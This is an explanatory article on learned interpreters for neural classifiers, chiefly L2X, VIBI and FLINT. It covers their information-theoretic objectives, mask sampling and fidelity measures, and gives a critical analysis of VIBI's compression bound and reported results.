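# VIBI, FLINT and other learned interpreters for deep classifiers: design and fidelity

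## What a learned interpreter is

A learned interpreter is a neural network built to explain the decisions of another neural network, the target classifier. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog", with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic whose parameters were adjusted during training. ResNet18, an image network used repeatedly in experiments on this subject, has about 11 million parameters. Someone could read all of them and still not know why the network classified the picture as a cat.

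The question still matters when test accuracy is good, because accuracy doesn't show which features a classifier relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. An explanation of one prediction showed that it depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

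### One input at a time, or one network for all inputs

That explanation came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and a standard point of comparison ever since. LIME starts afresh with every input. For an image, it divides the picture into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and represents the picture as a string of ones and zeros: 1 where a patch is present, 0 where plain grey replaces it. It then makes a large number of variants by greying out patches at random, runs the target classifier on each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results. Written out, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

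$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question on variant $z$, $z'$ is that variant's string of ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a factor that shrinks as the variant gets further from the original picture $x$. Only $K$ of the weights may differ from zero, so that a person can take the explanation in. A large positive weight marks a patch whose presence raises the probability of the class.

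The linear model only has to hold in the neighbourhood of $x$, so a simple model can describe a complicated network there. But each explanation takes a lot of computation. In 2016, explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but the method still has to run the classifier many times for each new picture.

A learned interpreter does most of that computation in advance. Its developers train it once on the target classifier's outputs over a whole dataset, and it then explains any new input in a single forward pass, or one run of the network. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes its method, L2X, as globally learning a local explainer, because training draws on the whole distribution of inputs while each explanation concerns one input. The paper compares L2X's single pass with the thousands of classifier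 evaluations that LIME requires per input. Later literature calls such explainers amortised, and the survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) divides the field into methods that fit a new explanation for each input and methods that train one explainer for all inputs.

Recent learned explainers save a lot of computing time. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.016 seconds per image for its learned explainer, against 13.6 seconds for a competing method that optimises each explanation separately. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series, uses a learned explainer that is about a thousand times faster than an exact computation taking 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. Training an explainer is worthwhile only if enough inputs need explaining, and for a dozen images LIME would be a better choice. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) puts the threshold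 at a moderate number of data points, more than about 1,000 in the related task of estimating what each training example contributes to a model.

Learned interpreters give up some quality for speed, though apparently not much. In *GRAIL* the learned explainer did worse than the exact computation on synthetic data with little signal. Schinagl and colleagues found that adding three correction steps on the individual image improved their explainer's scores over a single pass but took about half a second. A learned interpreter is also specific to the classifier it learned from. The same researchers retrained a classifier on pictures of sunglasses into which they had inserted a white circle. Their explainer, which had learned from the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of the class, and the circle appeared in the explanation only as the correction steps brought in the retrained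 classifier.

### Terms that sort the methods

An explanation is post-hoc if the classifier is fixed before the interpreter is trained, and by-design if the two train together or the classifier is itself the interpretable model. In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) made their method, VIBI, post-hoc, arguing that this leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, whereas learning the task and the explanation together may reduce it. However, a post-hoc interpreter is limited to what the classifier has already learned, and critics have long doubted how faithful such explanations are.

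FLINT (Framework to Learn with INTerpretation) covers both cases, but not on an equal footing. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, built it first for joint training. They look for a classifier $f$ and an interpreter $g$ that together minimise

$$L_{\text{pred}}(f) + L_{\text{int}}(f, g)$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises poor interpretation. The post-hoc version is a special case: hold a finished classifier fixed, drop the first term, and adjust only the interpreter. The difference matters for reading FLINT's results. In joint training the second term also acts on the classifier, which therefore becomes easier to interpret than it would otherwise have been. A good score there does not automatically carry over to a classifier that somebody else trained for accuracy alone.

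*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, from global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour across a dataset. L2X and VIBI give only local explanations. FLINT also gives global ones, by averaging its local scores over all the inputs that the classifier assigns to a class.

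Finally, interpreters differ in how much of the classifier they can access. A black-box method uses only the target classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one behind a commercial interface. L2X, VIBI and LIME are black-box methods. An interpreter with hidden-layer access also reads the classifier's internal activations, the intermediate numbers passed between its layers. FLINT requires this access, so it works only on networks whose internals are open, but it can use information that black-box methods lack.

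### Four quantities from information theory

The training objectives of these methods use four related quantities. Let $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ be the target classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" on some picture, and let $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ be the interpreter's.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and $p$ has an entropy of 0.47 bits. FLINT keeps explanations short by using entropy to penalise activity that spreads over many concepts at once.

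Cross-entropy measures how badly $q$ serves as a stand-in for $p$:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The value here is 0.80 bits. It rises steeply if the interpreter gives a low probability to a class to which the classifier gives a high probability, which is why it is the usual penalty for training one network to imitate another.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch alone:

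$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

In the example, the divergence is 0.33 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When the classifier is fixed, $H(p)$ is constant, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The order of the two distributions matters, however, because exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes the divergence to 0.45 bits. FLINT's printed loss puts the interpreter's probabilities first and the classifier's under the logarithm. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), which presents a related audio interpreter called L2I, has them the other way round. For a fixed classifier, the FLINT version taken by itself is lowest when the interpreter puts probability 1 on the classifier's favourite class. In the example, an interpreter that outputs $(1, 0)$ has a loss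 of 0.15 bits, while one that copies $p$ exactly has a loss of 0.47 bits. Both predict the same class, and the printed order may be only a slip of notation. If the formula is correct as printed, though, the interpreter's probabilities are not a reliable estimate of the classifier's confidence.

Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

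Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If a classifier labels half of all pictures "cat" and half "dog", and the patch around the ears always determines the label, then the content of that patch shares 1 bit of information with the label. A patch of unrelated background shares none. L2X is trained to select the parts of an input that share the most information with the classifier's output. VIBI does the same but adds a penalty on how much the selected parts reveal about the input as a whole.

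### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the interpreter and the classifier predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. If the classifier labels a cat "dog", an interpreter that also outputs "dog" counts as a match. This is broader than the local fidelity that Ribeiro and colleagues ask of LIME, which concerns how well the linear model approximates the classifier near one input.

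Faithfulness is a different matter. An explanation is faithful if the features it names are those that the classifier used. Two invented networks show how far apart the two properties can be:

- The target classifier outputs "boat" when the picture contains water.
- The interpreter outputs "boat" when the picture contains a hull, and names the hull as the reason.

If hulls and water always occur together in the test pictures, fidelity is 100% even though the explanation is wrong for every boat. Adding a photograph of a boat on a trailer to the test set would show the difference between the two networks.

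An interpreter with access to hidden layers works from quantities the classifier has computed, which reduces the room for this kind of error but does not remove it. In the FLINT paper, Parekh and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the classifier and interpreter share their early layers but differ in the last part. They add that the field has not agreed on a definition of faithfulness, especially for post-hoc methods. Fidelity, by contrast, takes one line of code to compute, which is probably one reason papers report it so often.

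### Selected parts and learned attributes

L2X (2018) and VIBI (first circulated in 2019, published in 2021) explain a classifier's decision by selecting parts of the input. One network, the selector, picks a few chunks (words, sentences or small squares of pixels), and a second network, the approximator, is trained to reproduce the classifier's output from those chunks alone. For a film review that a classifier had correctly labelled negative, the five words VIBI selected included "waste" and "horrible".

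Covert and colleagues place L2X and LIME in a class of 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of features. LIME runs the target classifier itself on the reduced inputs, whereas L2X gives the classifier only whole inputs and passes the reduced ones to the approximator. L2X therefore shows only that the selected chunks suffice for the approximator's prediction.

FLINT (circulated in 2020, published in 2021) and L2I (2022) use learned attributes. An attribute is a non-negative function of the input, computed from the classifier's hidden layers and meant to represent a concept. A simple linear model reproduces the classifier's output from a few dozen attributes. On a set of small photographs, one of FLINT's attributes responds mainly to wheels and counts towards both "car" and "truck". Training does not label this attribute, so a person has to work out its meaning from pictures that activate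 it strongly. L2I ties its attributes to a set of sound patterns fixed in advance, so that a user can listen to the explanation. L2I began as a post-hoc method, and *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) extended the approach to by-design training.

In the FLINT work, Parekh and colleagues classify methods by unit of explanation, type and scope. The excerpt below includes three methods not yet described. Gradient maps mark the pixels whose small changes most affect the output. Concept activation vectors use groups of example images to locate concepts in a classifier's hidden layers. SENN is a self-explaining network that computes its concepts and their weights anew for each input.

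| Method | Unit of explanation | Type | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Simplified input | Post-hoc | Local and global |
| Gradient maps | Raw input | Post-hoc | Local |
| L2X, VIBI | Raw input | Post-hoc | Local |
| Concept activation vectors | Concepts from outside | Post-hoc | Local and global |
| SENN | Learned concepts | By-design | Local |
| FLINT | Learned concepts | Both | Local and global |

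LIME counts as global because the LIME paper also proposes a way to choose a representative set of predictions and present their explanations together. The first column's distinction between "raw" and "simplified" input barely separates VIBI from LIME, since VIBI groups pixels into square chunks before selecting any, and the FLINT paper's comparison used square chunks for LIME as well. There is a clearer distinction between methods that point to places in the input and methods that name a concept, because a highlighted patch shows where to look but not what about the patch mattered.

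## How L2X and VIBI choose parts of the input

L2X and VIBI both use a selector and an approximator, and run the two networks in the same order. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes the sentence "I cough a lot at night" and predicts whether the speaker has flu. Each word is a chunk, so the sentence has six chunks, and the explanation can include two of them ($k = 2$).

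1. The selector takes the whole sentence $x$ and returns a probability $p_j(x)$ for each chunk $j$. The six probabilities add up to 1.
2. A random draw from these probabilities yields the mask $z$, a string of zeros with ones at the selected chunks. A string with exactly $k$ ones is called $k$-hot. In the example $z = (0,1,0,0,0,1)$, which keeps "cough" and "night".
3. Multiplying the input by the mask, entry by entry, gives the masked input $t = x \odot z$. Every number that represents a dropped word becomes zero.
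4. The approximator takes $t$ and returns class probabilities $q(y \mid t)$. Training compares these with the target classifier's probabilities for the whole sentence.

Training adjusts the selector and the approximator together. The target classifier's outputs serve as the training targets, so nobody has to label the data. After training, selection is no longer random. The selector ranks the chunks of a new input by $p_j(x)$ and returns the $k$ highest, without using the approximator.

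For images, each mask entry multiplies all the pixels in one chunk. MNIST's handwritten digits are 28×28 pixels, so 4×4 patches form a 7×7 grid of 49 chunks. The VIBI selector for these images is a small convolutional network whose last layer outputs one log-probability per patch. For film reviews, Bang and colleagues used a selector that processes the text in both directions and a convolutional approximator, although the classifier they were explaining was not convolutional. The approximator can be as complex as the task requires, but a complex approximator is as hard to interpret as the classifier. The explanation therefore consists only of the selected chunks and doesn't show how they lead to the prediction.

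### L2X: the most informative chunks

L2X looks for the selector $\mathcal{E}$ that solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} \; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X), \; |S| = k$$

where $S$ is the set of selected chunks, $X_S$ is their content, and $Y$ is a class drawn according to the target classifier's probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector picks, for each input $x$, the set $S$ that minimises

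$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid x}\bigl[-\log P(Y \mid x_S)\bigr]$$

$P(Y \mid x_S)$ is the classifier's average output over all inputs that share the selected chunks. The quantity is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output for this input and that average. Suppose the classifier gives a review a probability of 0.9 for "positive". If reviews with "great" in the same position get 0.85 on average, selecting "great" gives a cross-entropy of 0.48 bits. If reviews with "film" in the same position get 0.5 on average, selecting "film" gives 1 bit. If L2X can select only one word, it should select "great", because lower cross-entropy is better.

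The objective applies to whole sets of chunks, which matters when features are informative only in combination. Chen and colleagues built a ten-feature data set in which the label depends on the product of two features, neither of which is informative alone. L2X tied with DeepLIFT and SHAP for the best result on this data set. L2X beat all five competing methods on another data set, where the relevant features change from one example to the next.

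Nobody can compute $P(Y \mid x_S)$ for a real classifier, because that would require averaging over every input with the same chunks. The approximator takes its place, which turns the objective into a lower bound:

$$I(X_S; Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\bigr] + H(Y)$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P(Y \mid X_S)$ and the approximator's output. A better approximator therefore tightens the bound, and a poor one can make a good selection score poorly. $H(Y)$ does not depend on either network, so training only minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the approximator's. Filling the dropped patches with zeros lets one approximator handle every possible selection, such as all 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49.

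Chen and colleagues tested the selections by blanking out all other words and running the target classifier on the result. With ten words per review, the classifier's prediction matched its original one in over 90% of cases. People who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than people who read the full text (83.3%). For a classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8, four patches gave 95.8% agreement. Agreement with the target classifier is better evidence than agreement with the approximator, though the masked inputs are unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

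### VIBI: a penalty on what the explanation reveals

VIBI adds a second aim, taken from the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. A good representation, on this principle, keeps what is relevant to the output and discards everything else about the input. VIBI treats the masked input $t$ as the representation and looks for the selector that maximises

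$$I(t, y) - \beta\, I(x, t)$$

L2X maximises the prediction term $I(t,y)$. In VIBI, $\beta$ sets the weight of the compression term $I(x,t)$. With $\beta = 0$, VIBI is the same as L2X, and the VIBI paper's tables label the $\beta = 0$ results as L2X.

Neither term is computable, so both need bounds. For the prediction term VIBI uses the L2X bound with a different notation, $I(t,y) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid t)]$ plus a constant. The bound for the compression term comes from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, who trained image classifiers with a bottleneck in a hidden layer. Their network turns each picture into a random code $z$, and the rest of the network receives only $z$. For such a code,

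$$I(x, z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D\bigl(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, r(z)\bigr)$$

where $r(z)$ is any distribution that does not depend on the input. The bound is exact if $r$ equals the average distribution of codes over all inputs. If the codes for all pictures have the same distribution $r$, the right-hand side is zero and $z$ reveals nothing.

VIBI's approximator, however, receives $t = x \odot z$, which contains parts of the original picture as well as the mask. The paper bridges the difference with the inequality $I(x,t) \le I(x,z) + C$ and drops $C$ as a constant. In the supplement, Bang and colleagues derive it in these steps:

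$$I(x,t) \;\le\; I\bigl(x,(x,z)\bigr) \;=\; I(x,z) + H(x \mid z) \;\le\; I(x,z) + H(x)$$

The constant $C$ is therefore $H(x)$, the entropy of the entire input, which makes the bound useless as a limit on $I(x,t)$. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so $I(x,t) \le H(x)$ already holds for every selector. The bound in the supplement is looser than this by $I(x,z)$.

VIBI's training on MNIST treats the 50,000 training pictures as the whole distribution. If no two of them are identical, $H(x)$ is $\log_2 50{,}000$, or 15.6 bits. The masked input can never carry more information than this about the picture, and the bound can never fall below it, so lowering $I(x,z)$ only brings the bound closer to a limit that already holds.

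The quantity that VIBI penalises can even move in the opposite direction to the one it is supposed to limit:

- A selector that keeps the same four central patches of every picture has $I(x,z) = 0$, because the mask never changes. Yet $t$ shows the middle of every digit and reveals a good deal about it.
- A selector that keeps four blank patches, in different places for different pictures, has a positive $I(x,z)$. But if black pixels have the value zero, $t$ is the same all-zero picture every time and reveals nothing.

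The penalty limits how much the position of the selected chunks depends on the input. This may be useful because it reduces how much information about the class a selector can encode in the mask.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, apply the same kind of bottleneck to text classifiers that are interpretable by design and select sentences. They point out that a mask of all ones is independent of the input but lets all of it through. They therefore choose an $r$ under which each sentence has a small fixed probability $\pi$ of being kept. Their derivation also leaves an entropy term, $\pi H(x)$, which they drop because $\pi$ is fixed.

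In one experiment, Paranjape and colleagues found that the divergence between masks did not shorten the selection on its own. When they let training choose $\pi$ and still left out the entropy term, the selector kept 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in a fact-checking data set. When they restored the term, with a tuned number in place of the unknown $H(x)$, these shares fell to 45% and 14%.

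In VIBI, $k$ sets how many chunks an explanation keeps, so a finished explanation leaves out part of any input with more than $k$ chunks. Paranjape and colleagues object that VIBI lacks a sparse prior and so cannot guarantee an explanation shorter than the input. This seems too harsh for finished explanations. The objection is stronger for training, where the approximator receives a mask with no exact zeros.

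### Drawing chunks in a way that permits training

Drawing chunks at random prevents ordinary gradient training, which depends on how the loss changes when a probability $p_j$ changes slightly. A slight change usually leaves the drawn chunks unchanged. Adding up the loss over all possible selections would avoid the draw, but 211,876 selections per picture are too many. L2X and VIBI instead use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation.

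It starts from an exact method of drawing one chunk. For each chunk, take a uniform random number $e_j$ between 0 and 1 and turn it into the noise value $g_j = -\log(-\log e_j)$. Add $g_j$ to $\log p_j$ and pick the chunk with the largest sum. This procedure picks chunk $j$ with probability exactly $p_j$. The relaxation then replaces "pick the largest" with a set of weights that add up to 1:

$$c_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_i \exp\bigl((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\bigr)}$$

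The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the weights resemble a hard choice. To select $k$ chunks, L2X and VIBI repeat the procedure $k$ times with fresh noise and give each chunk the largest weight it received. The result is the soft mask $z^*$, which replaces $z$ during training.

Consider an input with four chunks, $k = 2$, a temperature of 0.5 and the following probabilities and noise:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 |
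|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p_j$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Noise, first draw | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weights, first draw | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Noise, second draw | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Weights, second draw | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Soft mask $z^*$ | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Chunk 2 gets the largest weight in the first draw, despite its lower probability, because its noise value was high. Chunk 1 gets the largest weight in the second, so a hard mask would be $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The soft mask scales down chunks 3 and 4 without removing them, and it also scales down chunk 2 by almost half.

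A person would hardly notice a patch at 3% of its brightness, but a neural network can multiply it by 30 or 40 in its first layer. The random noise makes the right factor uncertain, but the approximator may still learn to use chunks that the explanation leaves out. Good agreement during training therefore does not establish that the selected chunks are sufficient, so Bang and colleagues also report rationale fidelity, for which they set the unselected chunks to exactly zero.

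Leakage depends heavily on the temperature. With the same probabilities and noise, a temperature of 0.1 gives a soft mask of about $(1.00, 0.87, 0.00, 0.00)$, where chunk 3 has a weight of roughly $10^{-8}$. A temperature of 1 gives $(0.75, 0.49, 0.12, 0.04)$. Chen and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.1 for L2X. Bang and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 1 for both VIBI and L2X, so the L2X in their tests may have leaked more than the original.

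The $k$ draws are also independent, so they can land on the same chunk. In the example, two hard draws would coincide 36.5% of the time and leave a mask with only one chunk. The problem grows with $k$. If five particular words make up the right explanation, the selector does best by giving each a probability of 0.2. Five draws then cover all five words less than 4% of the time, and cover 3.4 of them on average.

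Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, removed the repetition. Their method adds noise to each chunk's score once and selects the $k$ chunks with the largest sums, so it never selects the same chunk twice. To keep the selection smooth, it applies $k$ successive softmax steps and, after each one, lowers each chunk's score according to the weight the chunk has already received. In their example, the review is "read the book forget the movie". L2X could select up to ten words but selected only some of these six, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52 when it was given only the selected words. The new method selected the whole review.

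On the film-review data, replacing the sampling step raised agreement from 90.7% to 91.7% for words and from 82.9% to 83.2% for sentences, though the second gain is small enough to be noise. The gains are probably modest because L2X ranks the chunks when it explains a new input, so repeated draws affect what the selector learns more than what it returns.

### What the compression term measures in practice

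With the soft mask in place, VIBI's training maximises

$$\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl[\log q\bigl(y_n \mid x_n \odot z^*_{n,l}\bigr) - \beta\, D\bigl(p(z^* \mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z^*)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

over $N$ training inputs, with $L$ soft masks for each. The VIBI paper does not specify $r$. It assumes only that suitable choices give the divergence a simple formula, which is not obvious for $z^*$, the largest of several random weights. The simplest workable reading compares the selector's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the $d$ chunks:

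$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{1/d} = \log d - H(p)$$

For the four chunks above, this comes to 0.24 nats. (A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits.) Counting both draws would double the figure, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The penalty is zero if the selector gives every chunk the same probability, and reaches its maximum of $\log d$ if the selector puts all the probability on one chunk. So training with this term pushes the selector to spread its probability more evenly. In the notes to an independent re-implementation of VIBI on GitHub, willisk also describes the term as effectively raising the entropy of the selection distribution, and calls it the only difference from L2X.

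Bang and colleagues argue that penalizing the mutual information between an explanation and the input can separate explanations that a limit on the number of chunks cannot. They imagine a film review in which "great" occurs many times and compare two explanations of equal length, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". They argue that "great, great" incurs the larger penalty because it shares more information with the review.

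The penalty term in VIBI's objective is the same whether the selected words repeat each other or differ. Suppose the selector gives two words in a ten-word review a probability of 0.46 each and the other eight 0.01 each. With a uniform prior $r$, the penalty is 1.22 nats whether the two favoured words are "great" and "great" or "great" and "thought-provoking", because the formula contains the probabilities and not the words. A non-uniform $r$ could treat early and late positions differently, but the penalty would still not depend on which words occupy them.

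Repetition can even lower the penalty. If six of the ten words are "great", the selector can spread its probability evenly over all six, and every draw still produces "great". The penalty is then 0.51 nats. If the selector instead splits the probability equally between one particular "great" and "thought-provoking", the penalty is 1.61 nats. So the redundant explanation gets the lower penalty in the kind of review that Bang and colleagues describe.

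The claim appears to be wrong even for the exact quantity $I(x,t)$. Assume that half of all reviews are positive and that word positions are ignored. If a selector returns "great, great" for every positive review and "awful, awful" for every negative one, its explanations carry 1 bit about the review. If it instead returns "great" or "awful" with one of eight equally common descriptive words, they carry 4 bits. Both kinds of explanation identify the class perfectly, so "great, great" scores higher under the bottleneck objective. A repeated word adds no information, so a penalty on information does not discourage it. The prediction term could raise the score of "thought-provoking" if the second word makes the classifier's output easier to predict, but L2X already has that term.

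### The effects of β, k and chunk size

A working bottleneck should break down at high values of $\beta$. All the information $t$ carries about the classifier's output comes from the input, so $I(t,y)$ cannot exceed $I(x,t)$. Once $\beta$ reaches 1, the objective $I(t,y) - \beta I(x,t)$ therefore cannot exceed zero, and an explanation made of blank corner patches already achieves zero. Alemi and colleagues observed this kind of collapse at a much lower $\beta$. Their digit classifier's error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, when the code carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

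VIBI's fidelity did not collapse at large $\beta$. Bang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100. For MNIST with four 4×4 patches, the approximator using soft masks agreed with the classifier on 95.3% of images at $\beta = 0$, 94.8% at 0.1 and 95.3% at 100. Strong pressure towards uniform probabilities would make the selection close to random, yet the approximator still recognised the digits. This could be because soft masks dim patches instead of removing them, or because the penalty never limited the content of the patches. Either way, the results do not fit the idea that $\beta$ controls how much the explanation reveals.

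The term may still help for a different reason. With no penalty, a selector can put nearly all its probability on one chunk, so repeated draws keep returning it. The other chunks then get little training, and their ranks at explanation time are partly arbitrary. Spreading the probabilities would give the second, third and fourth chunks more chances to be drawn during training. In that case $\beta$ would serve more to correct for independent draws than to measure brevity, and sampling without repetition might do this more directly. None of these papers tests that possibility.

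The number of chunks $k$ has a more predictable effect. With 4×4 patches and $\beta = 0.1$, agreement from soft masks rises from 94.8% for four patches to 97.5% for 20, but the explanation becomes much less brief, covering 41% of the picture instead of 8%. In the published paper, Bang and colleagues report that with a larger $k$, VIBI selects patches at or near those it chose with a smaller $k$, along with some that capture new features of the digit. The user has to set a single $k$ in advance for all inputs, so a digit that one stroke would identify gets as many patches as an ambiguous one.

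Chunk size affects how easily a person can interpret the result. The approximator does about equally well with 64 single pixels, 16 patches of 2×2 or four patches of 4×4, which all cover the same area, with soft-mask agreement of 95.9%, 94.8% and 94.8% at $\beta = 0.1$. But a person would struggle to recognise part of a digit in 64 scattered pixels, so VIBI groups raw features into units that people can identify. Bang and colleagues concede that this departs from the strict theory, in which the best explanation is the most compressed one.

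In text, changing the chunk size often changes the amount of text selected. At the same $\beta$, agreement is 74.4% for five separate words, 76.4% for one five-word phrase and 87.7% for one sentence. But sentences in this data set average about 22 words, so their higher agreement mostly comes from the extra text. The two five-word selections are a fairer comparison, and they show a gain of two percentage points from keeping neighbouring words together. A phrase can preserve "not good at all", whereas a selector that picks words separately may keep "good" and drop "not".

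## What VIBI's own tests and an independent retest found

Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on three classifiers. The first is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in order. It labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and gets 87% of held-out reviews right. The second is a small convolutional network that recognises MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. The third predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on the surface of an immune cell, binds to a given protein fragment. On the reviews and digits, Bang and colleagues compared VIBI with L2X, LIME, saliency maps (smoothed gradient maps) and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features.

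### Approximator fidelity and rationale fidelity

Bang and colleagues measure how well the approximator agrees with the target classifier in two ways. For approximator fidelity, they draw twelve soft masks for each input and average the approximator's predictions. For rationale fidelity, the approximator makes one prediction from a hard mask that keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked chunks. The VIBI results below use $\beta = 0.1$, and all figures are percentages.

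| Selection | Approximator, L2X | Approximator, VIBI | Rationale, L2X | Rationale, VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review: 1 sentence | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Review: 5 words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Review: 1 five-word phrase | 75.9 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Review: 3 five-word phrases | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| Digit: 4 patches of 4×4 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Digit: 6 patches of 4×4 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
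| Digit: 10 patches of 4×4 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

With four patches per digit, L2X scores half a point higher than VIBI on approximator fidelity but 12.5 points lower on rationale fidelity. Replacing the soft masks with the hard one lowers fidelity by 30 points for L2X and 17 for VIBI. Bang and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage through the soft masks.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Twelve draws of four patches can cover up to 48 of the 49 patches in a picture, so the averaged prediction may rest on far more than the four patches in the explanation. The approximator was also trained only on soft masks, so pictures with most patches completely black are unlike its training inputs. This might explain why L2X does worse with six patches than with four, even though a selector that can keep six could keep the same four and add two. Training a fresh approximator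 on hard masks would separate the loss due to the selected chunks from the loss due to unfamiliar inputs, but Bang and colleagues report no such test.

The scores for reviews are low in absolute terms. With five words, VIBI agrees with the two-class classifier 65.7% of the time, while a coin toss would agree half the time. L2X clearly beats VIBI in one case, scoring 69.4% to VIBI's 66.0% when the explanation consists of three five-word phrases.

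The other methods have only an approximator score, which comes from their own simple approximators. VIBI beats them in most settings, though SHAP ties with it at 94.8% on four patches and LIME beats it on five words, with 75.6%. Saliency maps agree with the review classifier only 39% to 42% of the time, and LIME agrees with it only 29.0% of the time when using one five-word phrase. Random guessing would agree about half the time, so these low scores suggest a fault in how the experiment adapted the methods to text. VIBI's large lead in those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

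### How much the penalty contributed

L2X is VIBI with $\beta = 0$, so Bang and colleagues credit VIBI's higher rationale fidelity to the compression term. But they trained each method three times and reported only the best result. The margins of error in their table, at most one percentage point, are the size expected from the number of test inputs alone and do not measure how much the score varies between training runs.

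The supplement gives rationale fidelity for each value of $\beta$, which offers a rough idea of that variation. For digits with 4×4 patches, the scores are:

| Patches | β = 0 (L2X) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| 6 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| 10 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
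| 20 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.3 |

With six patches, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.001 raises agreement by almost 35 points, and raising it further to 0.01 lowers agreement by 15. With a uniform prior, the penalty cannot exceed $\log 49$, or 3.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$ it therefore adds at most 0.004 nats to the loss, or 0.023 if each of the six draws counts separately. A term this small seems unlikely to improve agreement by 35 points. Chance variation in training is a more likely cause, and if it can change a score that much, a lead of 12.5 points is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

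The main comparison also uses the value of $\beta$ at which VIBI scores highest with four patches. Averaged over all six positive values, VIBI scores 69.3%, and its lead over L2X falls from 12.5 points to 4.3. With 20 patches, VIBI's average is about three points below L2X's score.

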